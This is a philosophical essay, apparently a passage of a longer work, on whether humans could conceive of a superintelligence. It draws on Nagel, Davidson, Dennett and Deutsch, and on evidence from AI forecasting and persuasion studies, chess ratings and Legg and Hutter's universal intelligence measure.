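Nagel needs only the possibility of ideas that no human could grasp, because he is arguing against people who say that inconceivable things are impossible. The claim that humans cannot conceive of a superintelligence needs the stronger premise that a superintelligence would actually have concepts we could not grasp. Nagel only stipulates that his superior beings are related to us as we are to nine-year-olds, just as Conitzer stipulated the distance between humans and ants.

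In *The View from Nowhere*, a talk that shares its title with Nagel's book, Brierley accepts the argument as strictly correct but tries to limit its reach. He argues that our concepts come from the physical effects things have on us, so the only things we could never specifically conceive of are those that never affect us, directly or through instruments. If so, we could conceive of a superintelligence, since it would affect us a great deal. But being affected by something is not enough to conceive of it, since lightning affects monkeys and they have no concept of an electron.

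### Davidson on translation

The most serious objection comes from Donald Davidson, who doubted that talk of wholly alien concepts makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he criticises the popular idea that different cultures, periods or species might organise the world by different systems of concepts, so that the thoughts of one have no counterpart in another. He noticed that people who say this usually go on to explain the alien system in plain English. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, claimed that Hopi and English embody metaphysical systems that cannot be calibrated with each other, but he then translated Hopi sentences into English to convey what they mean.

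Davidson ties concepts to language. He holds that two groups have different conceptual schemes only if nobody can translate between their languages. But he suspects that nothing could convince us an activity is a language if we can't translate any of it, because anything that showed we could not interpret the activity would also show that it was not speech. He admits that this sounds like settling the question by definition, so he offers an argument for it.

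Davidson's argument depends on the concept of truth. An alien set of concepts would have to be good for something, and the natural way to express this is that its users mostly say true things with it. An alien scheme would then be, in Davidson's words, "largely true but not translatable". But he thinks we can't understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true apart from translating it. The logician Alfred Tarski had proposed that any theory of truth for a language must yield, for each sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The right-hand side translates the sentence into our own language. Without that translation, we no longer know what we are claiming when we call the foreign sentence true.

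Davidson finds nothing mysterious in partial differences, however. He imagines a companion who watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If her eyesight is good, she probably uses the word "yawl" differently from us, and we can work this out because we agree with her about the sea, the boat and most other things. Davidson argues that we cannot find out what someone means without assuming that most of their beliefs are true, so interpretation always starts from a large body of agreement. That agreement lets us notice a few words that resist translation, but we would have no such agreement to rely on if nothing translated.

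Davidson also considers a way around the argument. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but Plutonian is too remote for us to translate ourselves. Similarly, an AI we talk to every day might report that it is in touch with a greater AI whose thoughts it cannot put into English. Davidson responds that we would have to ask how we knew the Saturnian was translating anything. If the Saturnian told us so, we should wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian.

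### Who wins?

Nagel counts Davidson among his opponents and answers him by extending the story of the nine-year-olds. He imagines a philosopher among them who wonders whether there are things that he and everyone like him can never understand. If the idea of such things were senseless, the philosopher would be talking nonsense, but we know that they exist.

Edward objects that Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in things we can't conceive of, but never discusses the argument from Tarski that led Davidson to depart from that view. Edward compares this to answering a determinist by explaining why people find free will intuitive.

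That is a fair complaint about Nagel's argument, but the nine-year-olds do expose a gap in Davidson's. Davidson concludes that we could not be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from our own. The nine-year-old philosopher is not in that position either. He cannot identify a single truth that is beyond him, and he might be guessing that such truths exist, but he is correct. So Davidson may be right about what anyone could have evidence for in advance, but such concepts could still exist.

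Edward offers another way to reconcile the two, using the example of a child who knows the rules of chess and sees a player resign. When the child asks why, the players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they show the moves on the board, but the child cannot follow. Tests show that the child will never follow an explanation this difficult, although easier ones cause no trouble. The child understands every word in the explanation, such as "king" and "move". Superior beings might be related to us in the same way. Everything they say could be translated into English, as Davidson requires, but some of the English sentences would be too difficult for any of us to understand.

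If Edward is right, defenders of the incapacity claim could replace premise 2 with the premise that there are thoughts we cannot follow even though we have every concept in them. Yampolskiy's hundred-factor loan decision was already an example. The revised premise is easier to believe but much less dramatic, because the child's difficulty differs only in degree from the difficulty most adults have with a grandmaster's analysis.

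The surviving part of Davidson's argument rules out only the most extreme version of the incapacity claim, that a superintelligence would share no concepts with us. We would have no grounds for saying that such a thing was thinking about anything. A machine that discussed the weather and the price of copper in good English would show that most of its concepts were ours. It could still have some that were not, and Davidson's account of partial failure of translation suggests how people might notice. They would find words they could not translate in sentences that otherwise made sense, and they could record what the machine applied those words to.

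### The monkey is not baffled

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of a later book by McGinn, Dennett (1991) accepts that some phenomena might defy human understanding forever. But he rejects the inference from the limits of monkeys to the limits of humans. A monkey can't understand the answer to a question about electrons, but it can't understand the question either. In Dennett's words, "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit." Humans do understand the questions about consciousness, and McGinn's own book sets them out well. Dennett therefore asks for a real example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely cannot understand its answer.

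McGinn said that human children are often in this position, at least for a while, and he compared us to five-year-olds trying to understand relativity. But five-year-olds can grow up to understand it. The Humean mind meets Dennett's condition only because McGinn designed it to. McGinn's other examples are a man born blind, who cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and humans, who cannot grasp what it is like to be a bat. Dennett objects that McGinn assumes these facts without arguing for them.

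Edward's imaginary chess child comes closest to the real case that Dennett wanted. The child asks why the player resigned and understands the question, but can never follow the answer. It would be surprising if no such people existed. Mathematics teachers meet students who understand what a theorem states but never manage to follow its proof. It is hard to show, though, that more time, a better teacher or better notation would have made no difference.

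Dennett thinks such aids matter a great deal. He writes that the brains we are born with could not manage long division without pencil and paper, let alone calculus. In his view, people off-load much of the mental work onto tools they have made, and language was the first and greatest of these. McGinn's claims about our limits would be uncontroversially true, he argues, if they were only about brains without these tools. Dennett thought computers were already extending what scientists could conceive. He also believed cognitive scientists had developed the sort of concept that McGinn declared out of reach, at a level of description between the feel of experience and the physical workings of the brain. Whether those concepts explain consciousness is still disputed.

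Dennett also finds a tension in the views of Chomsky and Fodor, who both celebrated people's ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. If we can understand all the sentences of our language, he asks, why can't we understand the ones that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness? The answer may be that, as the example of the chess child suggests, a person can know what every word means and how the words fit together without understanding what they mean together.

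Dennett's reply is a stronger objection to McGinn than to the incapacity claim, because McGinn was writing about a question that humans already ask. A superintelligence might be guided by concepts that answer questions no human has ever been able to ask, and we would then be no more baffled than Urban's chimp in front of the skyscraper. But an advocate of the incapacity claim who appeals only to such questions can't use what would be the best evidence for closure, a long and careful failure to answer a question we can ask.

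### Failing to grasp a theory and failing to have one

Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn confused two things people can mean when they say they don't understand something. They may mean that nobody has a true account of it, or that there is an account, perhaps an excellent one, but it never feels as though it makes sense. Vlerick and Boudry call a permanent failure of the first kind "representational closure" and a permanent failure to grasp the true theory intuitively "psychological closure".

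A theory can be intuitive without being accurate, and vice versa. For centuries astronomers easily understood Ptolemy's system, in which the sun goes round the earth, but it was false. Vlerick and Boudry's example of the opposite case is quantum mechanics, which Conitzer offered as some evidence of our limits. According to the usual account of superposition, a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps no human will ever find that natural, but physicists can still describe such particles accurately with Schrödinger's equation. Richard Feynman, who helped develop the theory, reportedly said that if you think you understand quantum mechanics, you don't. Vlerick and Boudry take him to mean that anyone who finds it intuitive must have replaced it with a simpler, mistaken picture.

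They compare this to how mathematicians calculate with infinity but struggle to imagine infinite space. They also point out that strange ideas can come to seem normal. Schoolchildren now learn that the earth moves, that creatures too small to see can kill people, and that solid objects are mostly empty space, all of which once seemed absurd.

They argue that McGinn set out to prove representational closure but offered evidence only of psychological closure. For example, he calls the link between brain and mind miraculous, eerie and faintly comic, and he writes elsewhere that the head spins. These reactions don't bear on whether scientists could find a true theory of consciousness. Scientists might find one, test it thoroughly and still feel that it can't be the whole story.

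The charge is partly unfair to the 1989 paper, because McGinn's argument there about perception, introspection and inference concerns which concepts people can arrive at. If the argument worked, it would establish representational closure. But Vlerick and Boudry have a point about its premises. At a crucial step, McGinn asks readers to imagine a perceptible property of the brain that would make its link with consciousness intelligible, and predicts that they will fail. A physicist in 1850 would also have failed to imagine an observable property of matter that would make superposition intelligible.

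Vlerick and Boudry say they have not shown that humans can represent everything. By their standard, proving representational closure would require showing that a question is closed to all possible future science. It is hard to see how anyone could show this for a theory that, by hypothesis, nobody can state. McGinn's thesis may therefore be true but never proved.

### The closure that the incapacity claim needs

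Psychological closure is not enough to show that humans cannot conceive of a superintelligence, because engineers could still model a machine whose concepts felt as strange to us as superposition does. Davidson's objection defeats total closure, the view that we share no concepts with the machine. If no possible mind could grasp a property, our own failure to grasp it would not put us at a disadvantage.

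The claim requires relative and partial representational closure, meaning that the machine can form some concepts that humans cannot, even with notebooks, computers and centuries of work. The machine's important choices must also depend on those concepts. Nagel gives a good reason to think that such concepts are possible, but no one discussed here has produced a convincing example. McGinn's example, consciousness, is the most carefully argued, but it concerns a problem that greater intelligence would not solve.

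Even if someone proved that a superintelligence would have such concepts, premise 4, that nobody can model a mind without them, would still need a defence. Edward's child cannot follow the forced checkmate but knows it takes four moves and which player would have won. McGinn's Humean mind cannot conceive of a molecule, but it could heat a sealed gas, write down the pressure at each temperature, and use the table to predict which boiler will burst. Both would be describing and predicting something they could never understand.

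Their predictions could fail outside the conditions they had measured. A chemist who knows about molecules can expect a gas to turn into a liquid when it gets cold enough, which makes the pressure drop faster than the table implies. A Humean mind that had measured only warm gases would have no reason to expect this until it happened.

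## Could any mind be that far above ours?

Nagel and Conitzer both stipulated a great distance between us and the minds they imagined. We might doubt that the distance could be so great for two reasons. First, people may already be able to reach every idea that any mind could reach, in which case premise 2 is false. Second, there may be a limit to how well any mind can think or perform, and people may already be close to it. A machine might then have many unfamiliar concepts and still not do much better than we do.

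### Deutsch's argument from universality

Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, holds that people can already reach every idea. In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Patel asked him why he expects AIs to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch took "fundamentally intelligent" to mean capable in principle of the same kinds of thinking, including science, art and falling in love. His answer has two parts, one about hardware and the other about explanations.

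The hardware half starts from the work of the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following fixed rules. He showed that one such machine can imitate all the others if someone writes their rules on its tape. Laptops can do this too, apart from their finite memory, and so can a person with a pencil and enough paper. Deutsch concludes that brains can run any program, subject only to limits of speed and memory. He accepts that these limits matter, since some route-planning problems would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he thinks we can always catch up with any other mind, because if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

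The other half is about whether some ideas need special hardware. Deutsch cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks aliens might understand things that are beyond us, just as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. On this view, more memory or speed wouldn't help us, because the aliens' hardware would be adapted to concepts we lack. Deutsch replies that a specialised piece of brain can only be another computer. It affects the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals and chemical changes could do the same job. Someone born without the part of the brain that produces love, or mathematical insight, could gain the ability from such a device. He concludes that people and AIs have the same range.

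### Patel's objections

Patel doubted that even humans all have the same range. He said that 21 to 24 percent of Americans in a national literacy survey scored at the lowest level, which means they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that some people have brain damage that only a repair could fix, but that this cannot be true of a quarter of the population. He said the others lack the right software, meaning the ideas and habits that the subject builds on, and often the wish to acquire them. He knew of someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. But some of his relatives had to migrate to an unfamiliar place, and they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

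Patel brought up identical twins who grew up in different families. He said that their IQs correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on two different days, which suggests that the differences between people are in the hardware. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere, and that researchers can control only for causes they have thought of. He suggested that IQ might depend on how adults treat a child between three and a half and four and a half, and that adults might unknowingly respond to some feature that identical twins share. Patel pointed out that parents would have to react reliably to a trait that no researcher has identified. Deutsch said that parents process a huge amount of information about their children without knowing what most of it is.

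He also asked whether a program could be powerful without being universal. His example was a neural network that learns from financial history and makes a trillion dollars. Deutsch thought such a program might find trades nobody else had noticed, but he credited the person who had the idea of building it. He said most economic value comes from new ideas, like the smartphone, that only a general intelligence could have.

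The twins' scores are less of a problem for Deutsch than they seem, because they measure how well people perform, while his claim is about what people could eventually understand. One computer can be a hundred times faster than another and still run the same programs. The literacy figures are more of a problem. Deutsch may be right about any particular person who never learns quantum computing, but he could explain every failure the same way, however hard the person had tried. When Patel asked what could falsify the related view that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch said it was a philosophical theory that no experiment could prove wrong.

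*Why do people think humans are stupid*, a post by DragonGod, defends universality, and a commenter asks at what IQ it begins. If people with an IQ of 90 have it and people with an IQ of 80 do not, why would those ten points determine whether someone can ever grasp an idea, when another ten would only save time? If there is no sharp boundary, universality comes in degrees, and some mind might have more of it than the cleverest human. Deutsch puts the boundary at brain damage, though he admits that people just above it differ little from people just below.

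### From computing to explaining

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson doubts that we could ever be like dogs to an AI. His reason is universality, the well-established result in computing that every machine above a certain threshold can simulate every other such machine, though some are slower. A Turing machine is above the threshold. It can check whether the brackets balance in an arbitrarily long formula, which a finite automaton cannot do because it has a fixed amount of memory. Aaronson writes that we know there are no machines as far above Turing machines as Turing machines are above finite automata.

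But simulating a mind is different from understanding its ideas. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the ones that come in. If the rules are good enough, people outside receive fluent answers, but the man does not understand them. Similarly, a person who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand would carry out every step of its thinking without understanding its ideas.

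Deutsch addresses this by saying that software matters as well as hardware. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody made intricate changes to its neurons. So on his view, apes have adequate hardware but can't understand quantum mechanics because they lack the program. He must be claiming that the human program, unlike the ape's, can reach every explanation there is.

No theorem about computers establishes that. A universal computer can compute every computable function, and theorists have defined that set exactly, but nobody has defined the set of all explanations. Another commenter on DragonGod's post compares languages to numeral systems. A system that can express every whole number would seem complete to someone who had never thought of fractions.

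Deutsch's main argument for the wider claim is that each supposed limit on our understanding is a bad explanation. Anyone can say that a problem is beyond us, just as anyone can say that a robot has secretly replaced Patel, but neither claim is worth believing without an explanation of why it would be true. Deutsch does accept limits that come with such an explanation. For example, he says that almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable, meaning they can be neither proved nor disproved. He adds that if a law of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists could call it f(x) and study its properties even though they could not calculate its values.

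This is a good reason to be suspicious when someone declares a particular problem insoluble, as McGinn did with consciousness. It is much weaker evidence that we have no limits. The philosopher among Nagel's nine-year-olds could also reject every proposed limit as a bad explanation and still have limits.

### A trillion steps by hand

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that Deutsch confuses what a mind can do in theory with how well it performs. All universal computers can run the same programs in theory, but nobody thinks they are equally capable, because their speed and memory differ.

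These differences can be enormous. Suppose a person performs one operation per second without ever sleeping or making a mistake. A trillion operations would take about 31,700 years, so anyone finishing today would have had to start during the last ice age. A language model with 500 billion weights needs roughly a trillion operations to produce one word, since it does about one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Working out a hundred-word answer by hand would take more than three million years.

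Aaronson accepts that minds can differ greatly in speed. Someone who thought 10,000 times faster than us would be "a pretty impressive fellow", he writes, but we could still understand events by replaying them in extreme slow motion. Replaying one day of his reasoning would take us 27 years. By then he would have had another 10,000 days, each of which would also take 27 years to replay.

Deutsch would answer that we could speed ourselves up. But if a computer does the calculation and reports the result, its owner cannot follow the reasoning behind it. If the computer becomes part of her brain, she may follow the reasoning, but she is no longer the kind of human the incapacity claim is about. Nagel's "us" excludes anyone who can form a concept only because her brain has been vastly improved, so he and Deutsch could both be right. Being able to understand something after such a change does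 not help us before it, just as a five-year-old who will probably understand mortgages at thirty is not helped by that if she is asked to sign one today.

Deutsch's reply to Rees also goes beyond speed and memory. A device that supplies a missing capacity for mathematical insight gives its user a new way of thinking. If humans can grasp an idea because they could be fitted with such a device, then apes can grasp quantum mechanics, because somebody could install a human mind in an ape. Deutsch describes that operation as creating a person, and few people would say it showed what apes can understand.

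Even if Deutsch is right, and minds differ only in speed and memory, the gap between a machine and us could be huge. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, imagines an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. If it had the information Einstein had in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then adds sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, each able to work with thousands of copies of itself. He thinks ordinary humans would have little left to do except understand the results and put them into practice.

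Nothing in this description requires a concept that we lack. Aaronson chose Einstein because he did not want to assume anything that might be impossible. So universality, if true, counts against the incapacity claim but does not make a superintelligence any less formidable.

The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that speed would achieve less than Aaronson expected. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra binary digit in the statement of a theory doubles the number of candidates, searching a thousand times faster lets a scientist consider theories only about ten digits longer, because 2^10 is 1,024. Scientists also have to wait for experiments, and faster thinking would not speed up particle accelerators or clinical trials. Aaronson answered the point about searching by noting that his machine would already have Einstein's talent for picking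 out the right theories. The point about experiments is harder to answer, and Aaronson had already conceded that his Einstein would wait excruciatingly long for the results.

### A bound on intelligence

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI capabilities, suggested in March 2026 that intelligence has an upper limit. He objected to people who talk about a future AI with an IQ of 10,000, as if intelligence were like height. He called it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compared increasing it to making a ball rounder, where improvements become marginal once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. The economist Noah Smith quotes him at length on the blog Noahpinion.

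Towell's critical reply, *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, explains the ratio as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. A guessing game shows why such a ratio would have a limit. Suppose somebody picks one of 1,024 objects and answers yes-or-no questions about it. No question is certain to rule out more than half of the remaining objects, so even a perfect player cannot guarantee finding the answer in fewer than ten questions. If a person needs twelve, a superintelligence could improve on her by only two.

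Chollet allowed that smart people are not quite at the bound. He also expected machines to have other advantages, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but wrote that people can get most of these from external tools. Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person when discussing where to get lunch, a choice that perhaps no machine could make much better.

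People learn a great deal from little evidence. Pinker noted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needed half a trillion words of training, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children get pretty good at language in three years. Children therefore learn much more efficiently than GPT-3 did, but both could still be far from the bound. A commenter on DragonGod's post thinks we probably are far from it. Human mental abilities have hardly changed in 20,000 years, so our ancestors built civilisations almost as soon as they were clever enough. That suggests we have about the minimum intelligence a civilisation requires.

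Towell argues that the human mind may be close to the best possible for the problems our ancestors faced but far from it for others. He also thinks Chollet is wrong about tools. A notebook can hold 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only about seven at a time, so she may never notice a pattern that depends on all 500. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A protein's shape depends on how very many of its parts interact at once. Scientists with supercomputers worked on the problem for decades before AlphaFold solved it, and Towell says no human can follow the reasoning behind its predictions.

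Smith thinks there may be many such patterns. He calls them "cloud laws", meaning regularities that technology can exploit but that are too diffuse and complex for one person to grasp or explain to another. Researchers spent decades looking for simple laws of human language and made little progress. Then language models learned to write like people, though nobody fully understands how. Smith wonders whether economies, plasmas and turbulent air follow cloud laws too. If they do, he argues, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with older tools could match an AI at science, because each member of the group has to grasp a pattern before passing it on.

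Cloud laws are better candidates than consciousness for the ideas that premise 2 requires, because more computing power would help a mind use them. Protein folding is a better example than language, because people have no knack for it, whereas any five-year-old can use the regularities of language without being able to state them. Even with protein folding, people may lack only a short statement of the pattern, as with Yampolskiy's loan network. Each step of AlphaFold's calculation is ordinary arithmetic, and people can say what AlphaFold does and check its predictions against real proteins.

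### Irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the world itself limits what any mind could achieve. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that machines are far better than people at chess but predict that machines will gain such a lead in relatively few real-world tasks. They argue that many other tasks have a high "irreducible error" because the events themselves are partly random, and that people are already near the limit this sets.

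Forecasting scores illustrate their point. Tournaments often score a forecast by squaring the difference between its probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q, the average score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where the first term is the irreducible error. Suppose a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and averages 0.21, while someone who says 60 percent averages 0.22. A superintelligence could improve on the second forecaster by only 0.01 on average.

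This assumes that the true chance is the same for everyone. A coin toss is 50–50 for an ordinary observer, but a machine with a fast enough camera could measure the coin's spin and predict the result more accurately. Likewise, a forecaster who knew every voter's intentions would find an election much less uncertain. More information can therefore reduce the supposedly irreducible error, though Smith points out that the gains may be small in chaotic systems. If a measurement error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days.

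Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view in his 2025 parable "The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect". In it, Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, counts himself among the top tier and doubts that anyone could be much better. He is wrong, since grandmasters are far better than he is. People who lose every game to two stronger players may not be able to tell which is stronger, or by how much, so our impression that no mind could be far above ours is weak evidence.

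A parable about chess cannot show that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, because they already accept that chess can be played far better than humans play it. They deny that forecasting elections is like chess in this respect. To show that they are wrong, we need results from the tasks they named.

### Forecasting in 2026

They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. That prediction looked safe in February 2026, when the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were ahead of every AI model, though it projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In March, superforecasters, the people with the best records, still led on another benchmark, ForecastBench, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench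 Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

The gap then closed quickly. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On September 5 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that other AIs came second and fifth.

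The prediction was that AI would not do meaningfully better than people, so parity does not refute it. It is also disputed whether AI has reached parity. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with scores that superforecasters achieved in a single exercise in 2024. Conditional questions, such as "if the Democrats win, how will that affect the chance of a stock market crash?", seem harder for AI than ordinary ones, and experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still worse at them than the top superforecasters. The Metaculus Cup is only one tournament, and its questions cover much more than geopolitics.

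Market prices offer some support for a ceiling. For some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. An AI system called Cassi and the median superforecaster came closest. We would expect this result if prices were near the limit that public information allows, but also if the best forecasters were already betting in those markets, since their judgment would then be part of the price.

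Other evidence suggests that it was possible to forecast much better than regular forecasters did. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead. Anyone who had seen only the regular forecasters might have concluded that their errors could not be reduced.

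A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen expects further progress. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that in half an hour an AI can do research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He thinks its judgment is generally worse than a person's, but that this matters less than he used to believe, because people often rely on judgment when they have no time for analysis. The AI also has flaws that look easy to fix, including trouble reading some web pages. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, its scores should level off soon, not far above those of the superforecasters, but there was no sign of this as of autumn 2026.

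### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The best recent evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

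The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. Those who returned moved opinions by 9.7 points after eight more hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. The AI moved opinions by 13.9 points, more than any of the 275 people in these two experiments.

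In another experiment, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, lists its predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or will soon falsify.

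The evidence on persuasion does not support so strong a verdict. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that tests like these would not count. They discounted an earlier study in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. People who change their minds about a policy or give away a few pence are not seriously acting against their own interests. Nobody has tested the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, and it would be very hard to do so ethically.

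Their reasons for the prediction look weaker. They thought people were already near the limit in persuasion, but the AI did much better than world-class debaters. They also wrote that human slowness is "irrelevant in most areas", but here it seems to have made the difference. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and reply length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

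Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The result at human speed fits Chollet's view that speed is separate from intelligence. But his other claim, that people can get a machine's advantages from external tools, is less convincing here, because no notebook would have let the debaters write 294 words in a second. They could have matched the AI by pasting in its replies, but then the AI would have been doing the persuading.

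## Can the difference be stated in numbers?

Hackenburg and colleagues reported that an AI moved opinions by 13.9 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, and readers needed no new concept to understand the result. Defenders of the sufficiency claim want to describe a superintelligence in the same way, by stating the gap between it and humans in meaningful units. IQ can't measure that gap because it only ranks people against one another, but several other measures continue above the level of the best human.

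### Chess ratings

Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, traces chess ratings to Arpad Elo, who devised them in the United States in the 1950s. The World Chess Federation adopted them in 1971. Players gain points when they do better than their ratings predict and lose points when they do worse. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

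E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. A player who is 400 points ahead expects 0.91, one who is 800 points ahead expects 0.99, and one who is 1,200 points ahead expects 0.999.

Equal gaps in chess ratings mean the same thing at every level, as long as results follow the rating formula, which is not true of IQ. A lead of 400 points makes the odds ten to one in favor of the higher-rated player, whether the players are beginners or chess programs. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on measures of AI, adds that these ratings can be converted into strengths with a true zero. A player with twice another's strength has twice the other's odds against any opponent, which corresponds to a lead of about 120 points. So "twice as good at chess" can have an exact meaning, even though "twice as intelligent" does not.

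Ratings also let people describe players that did not exist yet. Regan recalls that in 1990 Hsu and colleagues, who were building chess machines, forecast a rating of about 3,400 for a machine that examined a billion positions a second. The highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and a player rated 518 points higher would expect to score 0.95 points per game against him. Hsu and colleagues could say roughly how a player far beyond any human would do against a human seven years before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match.

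Head-to-head results stop being informative when the gap is very large. A player who is 1,200 points ahead gives up one point in a thousand games, and one who is 1,600 points ahead gives up one in ten thousand. Someone who played either opponent once a day for three months would probably lose every game and could not tell which was better. Testers get around this by having engines play each other and linking the results in a chain down to human players. But each link adds error, and most engine ratings come from separate lists that testers have not tied closely to the human one.

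Lewis points out that today's best engines would never lose to a human, even over millions of games. Taken literally, that would make them infinitely stronger than humans, which few chess players would accept. He thinks engines win partly by finding superhuman moves, but mostly because losing a high-level game takes a clear mistake, and only the human makes one. When two top engines play each other from the normal starting position, they almost always draw, so tournament organisers make them start from positions that favour one side. In any game that can be played perfectly, an engine that is already close to perfect can improve a great deal without winning more often.

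### Giving the human a head start

An older way to measure a large gap between chess players is to have the stronger one start with fewer pieces. In January 2016 the engine Komodo played four handicap games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world. Komodo started two games without a pawn. In another, it started without a rook and Nakamura started without a knight. In the last, Nakamura made four moves before Komodo made any. Nakamura drew the first three games and lost the fourth. In 2020 Komodo played a match against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon without one of its knights, and Smerdon won 5–1.

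Komodo would have won nearly every ordinary game against either man, but those wins would not have shown how much stronger it was. The handicap games suggest that its advantage over a grandmaster was worth more than a pawn but less than a knight.

That estimate did not last. Programmers have since trained a version of another engine, Leela, specifically to play without a knight, and it has beaten grandmasters in fast games. An ordinary engine chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply, so when it is a knight down it rates every move as losing. The new version keeps the position complicated, which leads people to make more mistakes. The handicap an engine can overcome therefore depends on how well it exploits human weaknesses as well as on how well it plays chess.

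This measure has a limit too. A perfect player who started without a queen would lose to another perfect player, and so could win only if the opponent made mistakes. The rules make it impossible for any mind, however superior, to checkmate with only a king.

### A definition that covers every possible machine

An Elo rating describes only how well a player does at one game. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to any machine at any task. They collected informal definitions of intelligence from experts and looked for what these had in common, which was roughly the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

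Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent whose intelligence we want to measure, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score. An environment μ is anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a maze, a chess opponent or a stock market. E is the set of all environments a computer could simulate whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

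K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) therefore gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a ten-digit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-digit program about a millionth.

Suppose there were only three environments, with programs one, two and three digits long, so that their weights were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. An agent that earned 0.8 in each of the two simplest environments and 0 in the third would score 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6. An agent that earned 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8 would score 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6. The formula therefore assigns the same intelligence to two agents with different abilities.

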